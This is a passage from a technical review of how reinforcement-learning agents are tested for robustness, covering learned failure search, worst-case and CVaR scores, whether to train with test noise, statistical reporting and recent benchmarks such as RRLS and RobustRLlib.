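A search can also look for failures under ordinary conditions. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. They left the physics unchanged and searched over starting conditions, which were the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid. They counted any collision with a wall or any fall as a failure.

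A well-trained agent fails too rarely for a neural network to learn from its failures, so the network was trained on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. The network learned to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. Each test of the finished agent drew many starting conditions from the usual distribution, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives medians over five agents.

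| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, learned search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time with random starts | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with learned search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. A random test of that length would still have had about a 7% chance of producing no falls.

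The same predictor can help estimate how often an agent fails. The program runs risky starts more often than they would naturally occur, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, it needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the learned search was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

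The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If the agent has developed a new weakness, the predictor may direct the search away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

They count simulator parameters among the conditions a tester can control, so the method could also search for harmful parameter shifts. Searching over per-step noise would be harder, because a force with three components, redrawn at each of 1,000 steps, would give the predictor 3,000 numbers as input instead of one pose.

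More recently, Wang and Liu (2025) searched over starting conditions in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*. They placed stray onions and dishes in the kitchen of a cooking game before play began. Simulating every arrangement would have taken too long, so they estimated how much each object would disturb the agent's usual choices and combined the most disruptive ones. These arrangements sharply reduced the agents' rewards. The estimate assumes that the effects of the objects add up, so it can miss objects that are harmful only together. The search also doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how likely each arrangement is.

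### Implausible worst cases and missed catastrophes

Suppose a walking robot scores 1,000 in 99 of 100 test conditions and 0 in the last, an icy slope. Another robot stands still and scores 50 in all of them, so it has the better worst-case score. Whether standing still is sensible or too cautious depends on how often the slope occurs, just as the better route past the cliff depended on the chance of a fall. A worst-case score doesn't take that frequency into account.

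A larger uncertainty set makes the problem worse. Herremans and colleagues' planner, which prepares for low-value next states near the predicted one, handled changes in Hopper's torso mass better as they widened the search radius to 0.075, but its performance dropped at 0.12. If the set is large enough, the adversary is like the wind that overpowers the cart's motor, and every policy fails the test.

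Random testing has the opposite weakness, as the 36 humanoid agents without a recorded failure show. Researchers have proposed several compromises.

One option is to limit how much the adversary can do over a whole episode. A cap on the force at each step still allows it to push at full strength throughout, so a tester may also cap the number of pushes. This second cap breaks rectangularity, because a push used in one state is no longer available in another. For a frozen policy in a small environment, the tester can easily fix this by including the number of pushes left in the adversary's state. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) uses a ratio instead of a fixed cap. It divides the accumulated cost to the agent by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance, so an adversary scores well only by doing a lot of damage with little force. The paper uses this ratio for training, but a tester could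 also report it for a frozen policy.

Another compromise is to admit only plausible disturbances. Wang and Liu allow only arrangements that could arise in normal play, and Uesato and colleagues allow only starting conditions from the training distribution. For a physical system, the tester can build the set of allowed transition models from measurements. If this set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, then with at least 95% probability the policy's true expected return is no lower than its worst-case score over the set. This guarantee requires the exact minimum or a lower bound on it. The score from a trained adversary isn't enough, because a better adversary might have found a lower one.

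The tester can also average over the worst few conditions instead of taking only the worst one. Pinto and colleagues describe this score, the conditional value at risk, as

CVaR_α = average of J(π, P′) over the worst share α of models P′

For the walking robot, the worst 10% of conditions are the icy slope and nine conditions in which it scores 1,000, so its CVaR is 900, compared with 50 for the robot that stands still. At α = 1%, the walking robot's CVaR is 0 again. To compute CVaR, the tester must specify how likely each condition is, which is not necessary for a worst-case score.

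Very rare failures barely change percentile scores, though. If a humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, the worst 1% contains 1,100 episodes and only one fall, which lowers their average by less than 0.1%. A tester who cares about such falls has to estimate their probability separately, which takes hundreds of thousands of runs with random episodes alone.

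## Whether the agent should be trained on the noise used in the test

In several experiments, agents trained with a disturbance switched on scored lower under that disturbance than agents trained without it. This is unexpected, because training a new agent under the disturbance is an obvious remedy when a frozen agent does badly, and the practice should raise its score.

### A grid of training noise against test noise

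To compare the two kinds of training, a researcher trains one agent at each of several noise levels, then freezes the agents and tests each one at every level. The scores form a grid with one row per training level and one column per test level. The diagonal contains the scores of agents tested at the same noise level they trained on.

The two routes past the cliff give the smallest such grid. Suppose each agent learns the better route for its own training environment. The agent trained without noise never slipped, so it takes the short route along the edge. The agent trained with noise had a 1% chance of falling at each step along the edge, so it takes the long route.

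| | Tested without slips | Tested with 1% slips |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 90 | 71 |
| Noise-trained | 84 | 84 |

The first row is the basic test, in which one frozen agent loses 19 points. Each column compares two agents in the same environment, and in both columns the diagonal entry is the higher one. With perfect learning this has to happen. If π_P is the best policy for the nominal model P, and π_P′ is the best for the perturbed model P′, then by definition

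J(π_P′, P′) ≥ J(π_P, P′)

Real agents have only the policies that a learning algorithm found with limited experience. Call these π_noisy and π_clean. The lead of the noise-trained agent in the noisy test is then

J(π_noisy, P′) − J(π_clean, P′) = M − L_noisy + L_clean

M is the return lost in the noisy environment by using π_P, the best policy for the clean environment, instead of π_P′, the best policy for the noisy one. It equals J(π_P′, P′) − J(π_P, P′) and is never negative. L_noisy is how far the noise-trained agent falls short of π_P′, and L_clean is how far the clean-trained agent falls short of π_P, both measured in the noisy environment. The clean-trained agent does better if L_noisy is larger than M + L_clean. In the cliff example, M is 12.7 points when the chance of a fall is 1%. At 0.3%, M is almost zero, so the result depends on the learning errors L_noisy and L_clean.

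Noise makes such errors more likely, because the agent needs more data to tell good actions from bad. At a 1% slip rate, an agent that tries the short route 20 times has a 13% chance of never falling. A crossing returns 90 if the agent doesn't fall and about −106 on average if it does, so the returns have a standard deviation of about 58 points. The agent needs about 80 crossings before the 12.7-point difference between the routes is twice the standard error. Without slips, it needs only one crossing by each route.

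### Pac-Man with and without practice in the noise

Bono and colleagues compared two entries from the same column of this grid. Both agents played in the noisy game, but one had trained in it and the other had trained in the noise-free game. They call the advantage of the agent trained without noise the indoor-training effect, after a tennis player who learns the strokes more easily indoors than in the wind.

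They used the small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout whose transition tables they could edit, and combined layouts, noise levels and opponents into 60 environments:

| Game | Layouts | Noise σ | Opponents | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 | 0, 0.1, 0.5 | Random ghost, two following ghosts, two teleporting ghosts | 33 |
| Pong | 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.5 | Random paddle, two following paddles | 18 |
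| Breakout | 3 | 0, 0.1, 0.5 | None | 9 |

Sixty is the number of environments, not the number in which clean-trained agents did better. The 60 include the noise-free games in which those agents learned.

Most of the agents used one of two tabular algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. After each step, both move the stored value Q(s,a) a twentieth of the way towards a target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + 0.05 [r + 0.9 Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

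In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent takes next, while in Q-learning it is the action with the highest stored value in the next state. Each algorithm ran with two exploration methods. The ε-greedy method picks a random action with a fixed probability, and the Boltzmann method tries every action but favours those with higher values. Each agent trained for 1,000 games and played 10 test games after every 10 training games. Each result is an average over 500 agents.

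On the hardest Pac-Man layout, the clean-trained agents scored higher in the noisy game than the noise-trained agents with both algorithms, both exploration methods and both noise levels. The gap remained after 1,000 games. Bono and colleagues report the same for the other two layouts, with random and following ghosts. In Pong and Breakout, the clean-trained agents did as well or better. The exceptions included Pac-Man games where the noise-trained agents finished ahead.

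They also tried DQN, a neural-network algorithm, training 50 agents on Pac-Man for 10,000 games each. They describe the results as consistent with their other results, but still list deep reinforcement learning as an open question in their discussion.

Noise in the table produces impossible jumps, so the researchers tried changes that make more sense within the games. Agents trained against random ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. MIT News reports the same outcome for a milder change, in which the ghosts moved normally but went up and down more often than left and right.

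In Pong the clean-trained agents won by a smaller margin, and the paper is inconsistent about which agents these were. The main text says they trained against a paddle that moves at random and were tested against one that follows the ball. The figure's caption and most of the captions in the supplement reverse this. The captions fit the tennis analogy of practising in calm conditions, because a paddle that usually follows the ball is more predictable than a random one. If the main text is right, the winners practised against the less predictable opponent, and an absence of noise can't explain their success.

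### The exploration explanation

To find out when clean training helps, Bono and colleagues listed every state-action pair that the agents had tried and calculated the percentage that only one of the two kinds of agent had tried. This percentage was low on average in games where the clean-trained agent won, meaning that both agents had explored much the same pairs, and significantly higher in games where the noise-trained agent won.

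This makes sense for agents that store each value separately. If clean training covers the states that occur in the noisy game, the clean-trained agent has learned values for all of them without interference. If the noise leads to states that never occur in clean training, only the noise-trained agent can have learned what to do there. Bono compares this to a tennis player who has only practised the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outside.

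The paper also reports rank correlations between D and the reward gap, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. These seem to have the wrong sign. The paper defines the gap as the clean-trained agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's, and D is higher where the noise-trained agent earns more, so the correlations should be negative. The positive values would make sense if the rewards were subtracted in the opposite order, but the paper doesn't show whether they were.

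The relationship is weak whether the correlation is positive or negative. Based on the squared correlations, each ranking accounts for 18% of the variation in the other for Pac-Man and 7% for Pong. D is also partly a result of the noise, because a jump can put the noise-trained agent in a state that the other agent never visits. The correlation therefore can't show that differences in exploration cause differences in score. A researcher would have to control exploration directly to show that, for example by starting both agents' training games from the same random selection of states.

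### How the clean-trained agent can win

An agent trained without noise can outperform a noise-trained agent in the noisy game only if the noise-trained agent has failed to learn the best policy for that game. The details of the Pac-Man experiment suggest why this happened so often.

Because each game uses a fresh transition table, the noise-trained agent can't learn where the jumps from a particular square lead. It can only prepare for the average table, which is roughly the nominal one with a share ε of uniform jumps mixed in (0.04 at low noise and 0.17 at high noise, if negative entries become 0). The value of an action in the noisy game is then

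Q′(s,a) = r + 0.9 (1 − ε) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V′(s′) + 0.9 ε V̄

where V′(s′) is the value of the next state and V̄ is the average value of all states. The last term is the same for every action. The noise therefore acts like a lower discount factor, 0.86 or 0.75 instead of 0.9, together with a fixed bonus or penalty for each step that the game lasts. The best player for the noisy game is a slightly more short-sighted version of the best player for the clean one. On a small board, this may change few moves, so M is probably small.

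Training with noise gives the agent less practice at ordinary play. In 20-step games, the agent takes about 71% of its steps before the first jump at low noise, and about 29% at high noise. It takes the rest from positions that ordinary play might never have produced. An agent trained without noise practices only ordinary play, which is also how every noisy test game begins.

The noise-trained agent learns little from those other positions if the game is large. In 1,000 games of 20 steps at low noise, it takes about 5,900 steps after a jump, so on the board with 409,600 states it can visit at most 1.4% of them that way. When a jump in a test game moves it to a random position, it will almost certainly have no useful values there. In a very small game, ordinary exploration may cover every state, so the clean-trained agent is prepared for the jumps too. Practice with random jumps should help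 a tabular agent most in games between these extremes, where it can visit many of the extra states often enough to learn from them.

The learning rate adds another difficulty, because every update moves the stored value by the same fraction and the value never settles. In the long run it fluctuates with a standard deviation of √(0.05/1.95), or 16%, of the standard deviation of its targets. Each jump pulls one target towards the value of an unrelated position, which makes the targets vary more. Further training at the same rate would not remove this error, but gradually lowering the rate would. Bono and colleagues took their learning settings from earlier work, so these may have suited the clean game better than the noisy one.

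They present the effect as a challenge to the assumption that training should match deployment as closely as possible. It does challenge that assumption as practical advice when training is limited to 1,000 games and the learning settings are fixed. But with unlimited training and a suitable learning rate, tabular Q-learning would find the best policy for the average noisy game, and the clean-trained agent could at most equal it.

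### A very small difference can be significant

Bono and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for their main comparisons, so chance alone would rarely produce such differences, but the differences may still be small. With 500 agents in each group, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to reach that threshold, whereas with five agents per group the gap would have to exceed three standard deviations. If the gap were a fifth of a standard deviation, a randomly chosen clean-trained agent would outscore a randomly chosen noise-trained one 56% of the time.

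The graphs don't show clearly how large the gaps are relative to the variation between agents. Their error bars are too small to see, and the captions describe them as standard deviations across the 500 agents. Standard deviations that small would be surprising for agents scored on only ten games each. Finishing a Pac-Man game earns 500 points and being caught loses 200, so if an agent were equally likely to do either, its ten-game average would have a standard deviation of about 110 points. The bars may instead show the standard error of the 500-agent average, which would be about 5 points.

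Someone choosing how to train a single agent needs to know the gap in points and the spread between agents. The p-value is more useful for judging whether the effect exists at all, and these games give strong evidence that it does.

### A pole that is harder to learn with noise

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and the adversarial method RAP on the cart-pole task with several levels of white noise, for a million steps each, and tested each agent across a range of noise levels. They did this separately for forces on the pole, forces on the cart and errors in the observations, and plotted the average returns as heat maps.

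Agents trained with little or no noise almost always did best, even in the noisier tests. The pattern depended on where the noise entered:

- **Force on the pole:** The return declined gradually as training noise increased. At high levels of test noise, agents trained with strong noise did slightly better, but still far from well.
- **Force on the cart:** Training noise made little difference, except at a few high levels where the return collapsed. Failed training runs could produce such isolated collapses.
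- **Observations:** Any noise during training reduced the return to nearly zero.

Glossop and colleagues tested whether the noise-trained agents had simply needed longer to learn a harder task by training PPO with forces on the pole for 1.5 and 2 million steps. The noise-trained agents' scores got worse, and their small advantage in the noisiest tests shrank. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation that they had too little training data, at least for up to twice the original number of steps.

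A higher score for the clean-trained policy doesn't show that training without noise gives the best possible policy for a noisy cart. The noise-trained agent could have learned that same policy, so where it scores lower, its training missed a better policy that was available to it. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agent fails to learn the cart and the noise at the same time. But white noise has no pattern to learn from one step to the next, so it more likely hinders training by obscuring which actions helped.

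Their supplement contains evidence in favour of training with disturbances. RARL, which trains against an adversary that pushes the pole, had an error of 8.1 under random pushes of up to 1 unit, compared with 20.1 for ordinary PPO. When nothing disturbed the pole, however, RARL's error was 3.0 and PPO's was 0.2. Dynamics randomisation did better still under random pushes, reducing PPO's error from 20.6 to 1.5 at its widest range of pole lengths and masses. The heat maps are therefore evidence only against adding white noise to training on this task.

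### A walking robot that benefits from noise

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a more favourable result for two kinds of noise. The researchers trained PPO on Walker2d, the two-legged robot, either without noise or at a noise level of 0.2. They trained 12 agents per condition and tested each on 20 episodes. Each cell gives the average return of the agents trained without noise, followed by that of the agents trained with it.

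| Kind of noise | Test level 0 | Test level 0.2 | Test level 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 3,724 / 3,683 | 2,522 / 3,036 | 938 / 1,304 |
| Actions | 3,679 / 3,597 | 2,096 / 3,044 | 920 / 1,952 |
| Physics redrawn at each step | 3,756 / 3,762 | 3,134 / 3,225 | 2,529 / 2,660 |
| Physics redrawn for each trial | 3,725 / 3,418 | 3,229 / 2,985 | 2,462 / 2,468 |

Training with action noise reduced the return by 2% in the test without noise, but raised it by 45% when the test noise matched the training level and more than doubled it when the test noise was twice that level. Training with observation noise helped less.

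In the last two rows, the researchers varied the robot's mass, friction, gravity and the wind, and found no clear benefit from noisy training. If the reported spreads are standard deviations between agents, the gain from noisy training is about four standard errors for action noise at level 0.2, but half a standard error for physics redrawn at each step. There was also less to gain, because redrawing the physics at level 0.2 reduced the clean-trained agents' return by only 17%, while action noise reduced it by 43%.

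These results seem to contradict the heat maps, since both experiments used PPO and added noise to observations during training. The difference may be largely due to the task. The same researchers also trained PPO with noisy observations on two pole-balancing tasks, and they summarised each agent's returns over a range of test levels in a single score. In tests with observation noise, training with noise raised this score from 966 to 1,456 on Walker2d but lowered it from 130 to 54 on the single pole and from 923 to 161 on a double pole. The noise-trained agents had evidently not learned the double-pole task, since they scored only 313 when the physics varied and the observations were accurate, compared with 7,495 for agents trained without noise.

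A balancing task leaves little room for errors in the observations. In Gymnasium's version, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12°, or about 0.2 radians. If the noise adds a typical error of that size to the angle, the agent often can't tell which way the pole is leaning. Similar noise in a walking robot's joint angles may matter less, because the robot has more sensors and a wider range of workable movements.

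The Walker2d agents also show why the training curve is a poor guide to what an agent has learned. Agents trained with noisy observations had an average return of 1,424 during training, but scored 3,036 when they were frozen and tested at the same noise level. An algorithm like PPO chooses its actions partly at random during training, and this exploration may have added to the effects of the noise. A researcher who compared training curves would have rejected agents that did well in the test.

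### Noise that helps the agent explore

Training with noise can even raise an agent's score in a test without noise. In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained agents in small artificial environments with eight states and eight actions. With a chosen probability, the environment replaced the correct next state with a different, random one. They then tested the agents without this noise, using 10 random seeds per setting.

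The training scores fell clearly even at a noise probability of 0.02, but the test scores were much less sensitive to the noise. After training with transition noise, agents using the algorithm A3C did better in the clean test, and DQN agents improved slightly. Rajan and colleagues suggest that A3C explored too little on its own and that the noise made up for this. They also found that transition noise helped in some Atari games, and again attribute the gain to poorly tuned exploration.

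Their toy environments make this explanation especially plausible. Each of the eight actions leads to a different state, so a random next state is always one that another action would have produced. Transition noise therefore has the same effect as sometimes executing a different action, much as an ε-greedy agent does when it explores. This shows the agent more of the environment, but unlike an exploring agent, it credits the result to the action it chose, so some of what it learns about its actions is wrong. When Rajan and colleagues also added strong noise to the rewards, the benefit for A3C was no longer clear.

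In Bono and colleagues' games, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy test than agents trained with it. In the toy environments here, training with noise gave better results even when the test had none. If learning were perfect, no agent could beat one trained under the same conditions as the test. The noise in Pac-Man leads to positions that no action could reach, and a large game has too many of them to learn. In the toy environments, the noise leads to a few states that the agent needs to know about anyway.

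Exploration also exposes an agent to disturbances during clean training. A SARSA agent learns the value of its behaviour including its own random moves. On Sutton and Barto's cliff grid, this leads it to prefer the safer path even though the grid's transitions are deterministic. Such an agent has had some practice coping with wrong moves before anyone tests it under action noise.

### Evidence from 2026

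More recently, Bordne and Biedenkapp studied how noise disrupts learning in neural networks. They started from the heat maps' result for noisy observations and investigated why such noise impaired their SAC agents so badly on the two harder tasks, which used a humanoid and a four-legged robot.

Low scores on the diagonal partly reflect a failure to learn, not only the difficulty that noise adds for any policy. When Bordne and Biedenkapp reset the networks' weights every 200,000 steps but kept the recorded experience, the agents scored higher at the same noise levels, so better policies existed that ordinary SAC had not found. The advantage of resets grew with the noise in the observations.

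They measured two possible causes. One is a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to fit new data as training continues. Noise made this worse on the harder tasks, but on the easiest one it helped the networks stay adaptable. The other is instability in the value estimates. With strong noise in the observations, the values that SAC estimated for the four-legged robot grew far too large, and training didn't recover. More training steps would not repair a failure of this kind, which may be relevant to why longer training didn't help on the cart and pole. (PPO learns its values differently, so the cause there may not be the same.)

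Bordne and Biedenkapp did not test noise in the transitions, so their results support the general idea that noise can damage learning but don't replicate the indoor-training effect.

Results for agents that operate software are also mixed. In *ENVS* (2026), agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning completed 21.7% of 300 noisy tasks if they had trained with noise and 23.7% if they hadn't, a difference of six tasks. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), training with noise improved scores on tests both with and without noise.

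### Reporting both agents

Training with or without the test noise can produce the higher score in the noisy test, so a researcher who wants to know how well an agent can cope with a disturbance should train agents both ways and report both scores. The researcher should also report their scores in the clean test, because RARL raised scores under random pushes but greatly lowered them when nothing pushed the pole.

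The report should also give the number of environment steps, the number of training runs and the tuning effort for each agent. Using the same learning settings for both agents favours the agent trained in the environment where those settings were tuned. If a researcher tunes the settings on the clean task and then trains both agents with them, a win for the clean-trained agent may be due more to the tuning than to the noise.

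When the clean-trained agent scores higher, its score is a lower bound on what the noise-trained agent could have achieved. The researcher can then train the noise-trained agent for longer, lower its learning rate or start it from the clean-trained policy. If it catches up, the original gap came from the training procedure. Even if it doesn't, the best policy for the noisy environment may still be better than both agents' policies. On the cliff with 1% slips, for example, a clean-trained agent that scores 71 would beat a poorly optimized noise-trained agent that scores 65, although either would score 84 by taking the long route.

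## Scoring the test and comparing algorithms

Running a frozen agent at several noise levels produces hundreds or thousands of returns. To compare agents, testers have to reduce these returns to a few summary statistics, and the choice of statistics can change which agent ranks higher.

### Two robots and eight scores

Suppose two simulated robots walk along a track for a fixed time, and the return is the distance they cover in metres. The fast robot covers 1,000 metres unless it falls, and a fall counts as 0. The slow robot never falls, and at any given noise level it covers the same distance in every episode. Their average returns are:

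| Noise level | 0 (nominal) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast robot | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 400 | 100 |
| Slow robot | 600 | 590 | 570 | 540 | 500 |

The common scores turn these results into quite different verdicts:

| Score | How the tester computes it | Fast robot | Slow robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at level 1 | Average over episodes | 900 | 590 |
| Return at level 4 | Average over episodes | 100 | 500 |
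| Drop from nominal at level 1 | J(π, P) − J(π, P′) | 100 | 10 |
| Share of nominal kept at level 1 | J(π, P′) / J(π, P) | 90% | 98% |
| Area under the curve | Average height of the line joining the five returns | 637.5 | 562.5 |
| Minimum over the set | Lowest of the five returns | 100 | 500 |
| Mean of the worst 5% at level 1 | Average over the lowest-scoring 5% of episodes | 0 | 590 |
| Failure rate at level 1 | Share of episodes with a fall | 10% | 0% |

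At level 1, the fast robot covers about 50% more ground on average, but the slow robot has the smaller drop, the larger share kept, the better worst 5% and the lower failure rate. The fast robot is the better choice if a fall only means starting again, but the slow robot is better if a fall wrecks an expensive machine.

The area under the curve gives equal weight to every part of the noise range, even parts that rarely occur in use, and it depends on where the tester stops. Suppose the tester adds levels 5 and 6, at which the fast robot always falls and the slow one covers 450 and 400 metres. The fast robot's area becomes 433 and the slow robot's 525, so the slow robot now scores higher. The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. If the job requires 700 metres, the slow robot fails in every episode.

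A robot that performs poorly without noise can look robust because it has little return to lose, like the cart's policy that always pushes right. For example, a robot that shuffles forward 50 metres at every noise level keeps 100% of its nominal return and never falls.

Qiao and colleagues measure robustness by the percentage drop in score. On one HalfCheetah dataset, their method falls from 67.4 to 54.4 when the joints are mildly restricted, a loss of 19.3%, while a rival method, OTDF, loses more than half its score. But OTDF scores 79.6 on the unrestricted robot, 12 points more than their method. It would have needed to keep 68% of that score to match their method on the restricted robot.

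### Putting different tasks on one scale

The share of its nominal return that an agent keeps under perturbation makes no sense as a score if returns can be negative. In FetchReach, where a robot arm reaches for a target, the return is minus the accumulated distance to the target. An agent whose return worsens from −0.5 to −1.0 would score 200%.

Chen and colleagues avoid this in RobustRLlib by converting each average return R to a normalised score:

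S = 100 (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

For FetchReach, R_min is −8.42, the return of a random policy, and R_max is 0. With these values, the agent's score falls from 94 to 88. Scores can fall below 0 if an agent does worse than R_min, or exceed 100 if it does better than R_max.

However, the upper reference differs between tasks. On Hopper it is an expert's return, on a car-racing game it is the score at which the game counts as solved, and on one of the mazes it is the score that IQL, one of the compared algorithms, achieved without perturbations. A lead of 10 points corresponds to 325 units of return on Hopper and a third of a goal per 300 steps in that maze, but averaging over tasks counts the two as equal.

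### Training runs and evaluation episodes

An algorithm produces a different agent each time it runs with a new random seed, and each agent's return varies between episodes. Suppose the agents' true average returns have a standard deviation of 300, and a single agent's return has a standard deviation of 400 between episodes. With S training runs and E episodes per agent, the standard error of the overall average is

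√(300²/S + 400²/(S × E))

| Training runs | Episodes per agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 303 |
| 5 | 20 | 140 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 134 |
| 10 | 10 | 103 |
| 20 | 5 | 78 |

Spreading 100 episodes over more agents reduces the standard error a lot, whereas testing the same five agents for 100 times as long barely reduces it. Treating the 100 episodes from five agents as independent would give a standard error of 50 instead of 140.

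This applies to claims about an algorithm. If someone plans to use one particular agent, the other agents the algorithm might have produced don't matter, and 100 episodes give a standard error of 40.

Testers can make comparisons more precise by giving both agents the same random draws, such as the same starting positions and the same gusts. If the two returns in each pair have a correlation ρ and the same standard deviation σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

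σ √(2(1 − ρ))

With σ = 400, this is 566 for independent draws and 253 for ρ = 0.8. Pairing is then as precise as running five times as many episodes with independent draws. But the paired draws have to stay aligned. If a program takes all its random numbers from one sequence and one robot falls early, the two robots will face different gusts from then on. Chen and colleagues' software gives each perturbation its own seeded sequence.

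Pairing doesn't reduce the differences between training runs. It also gives all agents the same random draws, so unusually easy or hard draws affect all their scores. Chen and colleagues test each agent for 20 episodes with the same evaluation seed, so the 100 episodes behind a result cover only 20 sets of draws.

### When no episode fails

Suppose an agent completes all its test episodes without a failure. If it fails with probability p per episode, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

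p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 20 episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 14%, and after 100 it is 3%. For example, an agent that falls in one episode out of eight has a 7% chance of getting through 20 episodes without a fall. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure, and the simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell in far fewer than 0.1% of episodes.

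The limit of 3% requires 100 independent episodes. Running five agents for 20 episodes each gives little information about the next agent the algorithm will produce. By the same formula with n = 5, up to 45% of training runs could produce a bad agent even if none of the five tested agents is bad.

The mean of the worst few percent has a similar problem in small samples. With 20 episodes, the worst 5% is a single episode. If an agent has a 1% chance of a disastrous episode, 82% of 20-episode samples will contain no disaster, and the score will look fine.

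### Perturbations kept out of training

A researcher who tries several learning rates and keeps the one that scores best in gusts of 5 newtons has adapted the agent to that test, even if the agent never trained in wind. To avoid this, the researcher can use one group of perturbations to choose the settings and the saved version of the agent, then report scores on another group.

Choosing the best of many algorithms also inflates its score, just as taking the lowest of many estimates makes the worst case look worse than it is. If 12 equally good algorithms each have a standard error of 3 points, the top one will score on average about 5 points above its true level.

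Test perturbations are harder to keep out of training when the training method also perturbs the dynamics. If the tester draws masses or frictions from the range used for dynamics randomisation, the test measures how well the agent learned its training conditions. Comparing this agent with one trained only in the nominal environment is fair if the designers of a real system would know the range in advance. To test how agents handle unforeseen changes, the tester needs values outside the range or a different kind of change.

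Chen and colleagues test a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, under six conditions inside the training ranges, 18 on the boundary and five outside. The robot's links, for example, weigh between 0.7 and 1.3 times their nominal mass in training and 1.5 times in the hardest test. Robots trained under randomisation were exposed to the conditions inside the ranges, but no robot was trained on those outside.

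### What the benchmarks change

Researchers have built several public collections of tests so that they can test new algorithms under the same perturbations as earlier ones. The Real-World RL suite, which Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described in 2020, covers practical difficulties such as delays. RRLS followed in 2024, Robust-Gymnasium in 2025 and RobustRLlib in October 2026. The table follows a comparison by Chen and colleagues, who count only what the makers of each benchmark evaluated. The four parts of the loop are observations, actions, transitions, and rewards or costs.

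| | Real-World RL suite | RRLS | Robust-Gymnasium | RobustRLlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the loop perturbed | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Delays | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Changed scenes or goals | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several changes at once | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Robust algorithms evaluated | 0 | 4 | 4 | 17 |

RRLS is the most focused benchmark for testing changes in transition dynamics alone. It changes masses and friction, or applies forces to chosen body parts, in six MuJoCo tasks. Robust-Gymnasium has more than 60 tasks, and its environment changes include gravity, wind, the length of a robot's legs and a second robot arm that gets in the way. *OmniPiano*, from November 2026, adds 216 perturbed piano-playing tasks.

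None of these is yet a common standard. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption.

### The best average and the best worst case

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (*RRLS*, 2024) show with real algorithms that the average and the minimum can favour different agents. They tested each agent at evenly spaced combinations of three physical parameters, such as the masses of the torso and two legs. They ran each algorithm with ten training seeds and tested each agent for five episodes per combination.

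All the algorithms build on TD3, a standard method for continuous control. The table compares a version that adds dynamics randomisation with M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that searches for the parameter values with the lowest expected return.

| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, randomisation | Average, M2TD3 | Average, randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,323 | 20 | 5,577 | 7,501 |
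| HalfCheetah | 2,032 | 2,211 | 4,001 | 6,170 |
| Hopper | 274 | 245 | 1,193 | 1,688 |
| Humanoid standing up | 71,901 | 64,887 | 109,598 | 110,940 |
| Walker | 2,214 | 1,318 | 4,311 | 4,611 |

M2TD3 has the better worst case on four of the five tasks, and randomisation has the better average on all of them. On Ant, a four-legged robot, both leads are far too large to be chance. M2TD3 leads by nearly ten standard errors in the worst case, and randomisation leads by more than 17 in the average. M2TD3's other worst-case leads are much less certain, at 1.8 standard errors on Walker and less than one on both Hopper and the humanoid. Zouitine and colleagues warn that high variance prevents firm conclusions in many of the environments.

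Their common scale for the tasks makes this variance easy to see. It sets ordinary TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1 on each task. On the humanoid, the two algorithms' worst-case scores differ by about 7,300 points, while the standard deviation across M2TD3's training runs is 24,300. M2TD3's score on the common scale is therefore 1.0 with a standard deviation of 3.3, and an average over tasks that includes it is mostly noise.

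RARL, which trains against an adversary that applies forces, had a higher worst-case return than ordinary TD3 on all five tasks but a lower average return on three. Its worst-case gain can also be of little use, as on HalfCheetah, where the return rose from −546 to −212 but stayed negative.

M2TD3 and randomisation trained on the parameter ranges that the test covers, while ordinary TD3 trained only on the nominal values. The ranges are also lopsided. Ant's torso has a nominal mass of 0.33, and the test uses evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 3.0, so more than 90% of the range is heavier than nominal. One leg can weigh 75 times its nominal mass. The average score therefore mostly measures how well the agents control robots much heavier than the standard one.

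### Training with the disturbance or only testing with it

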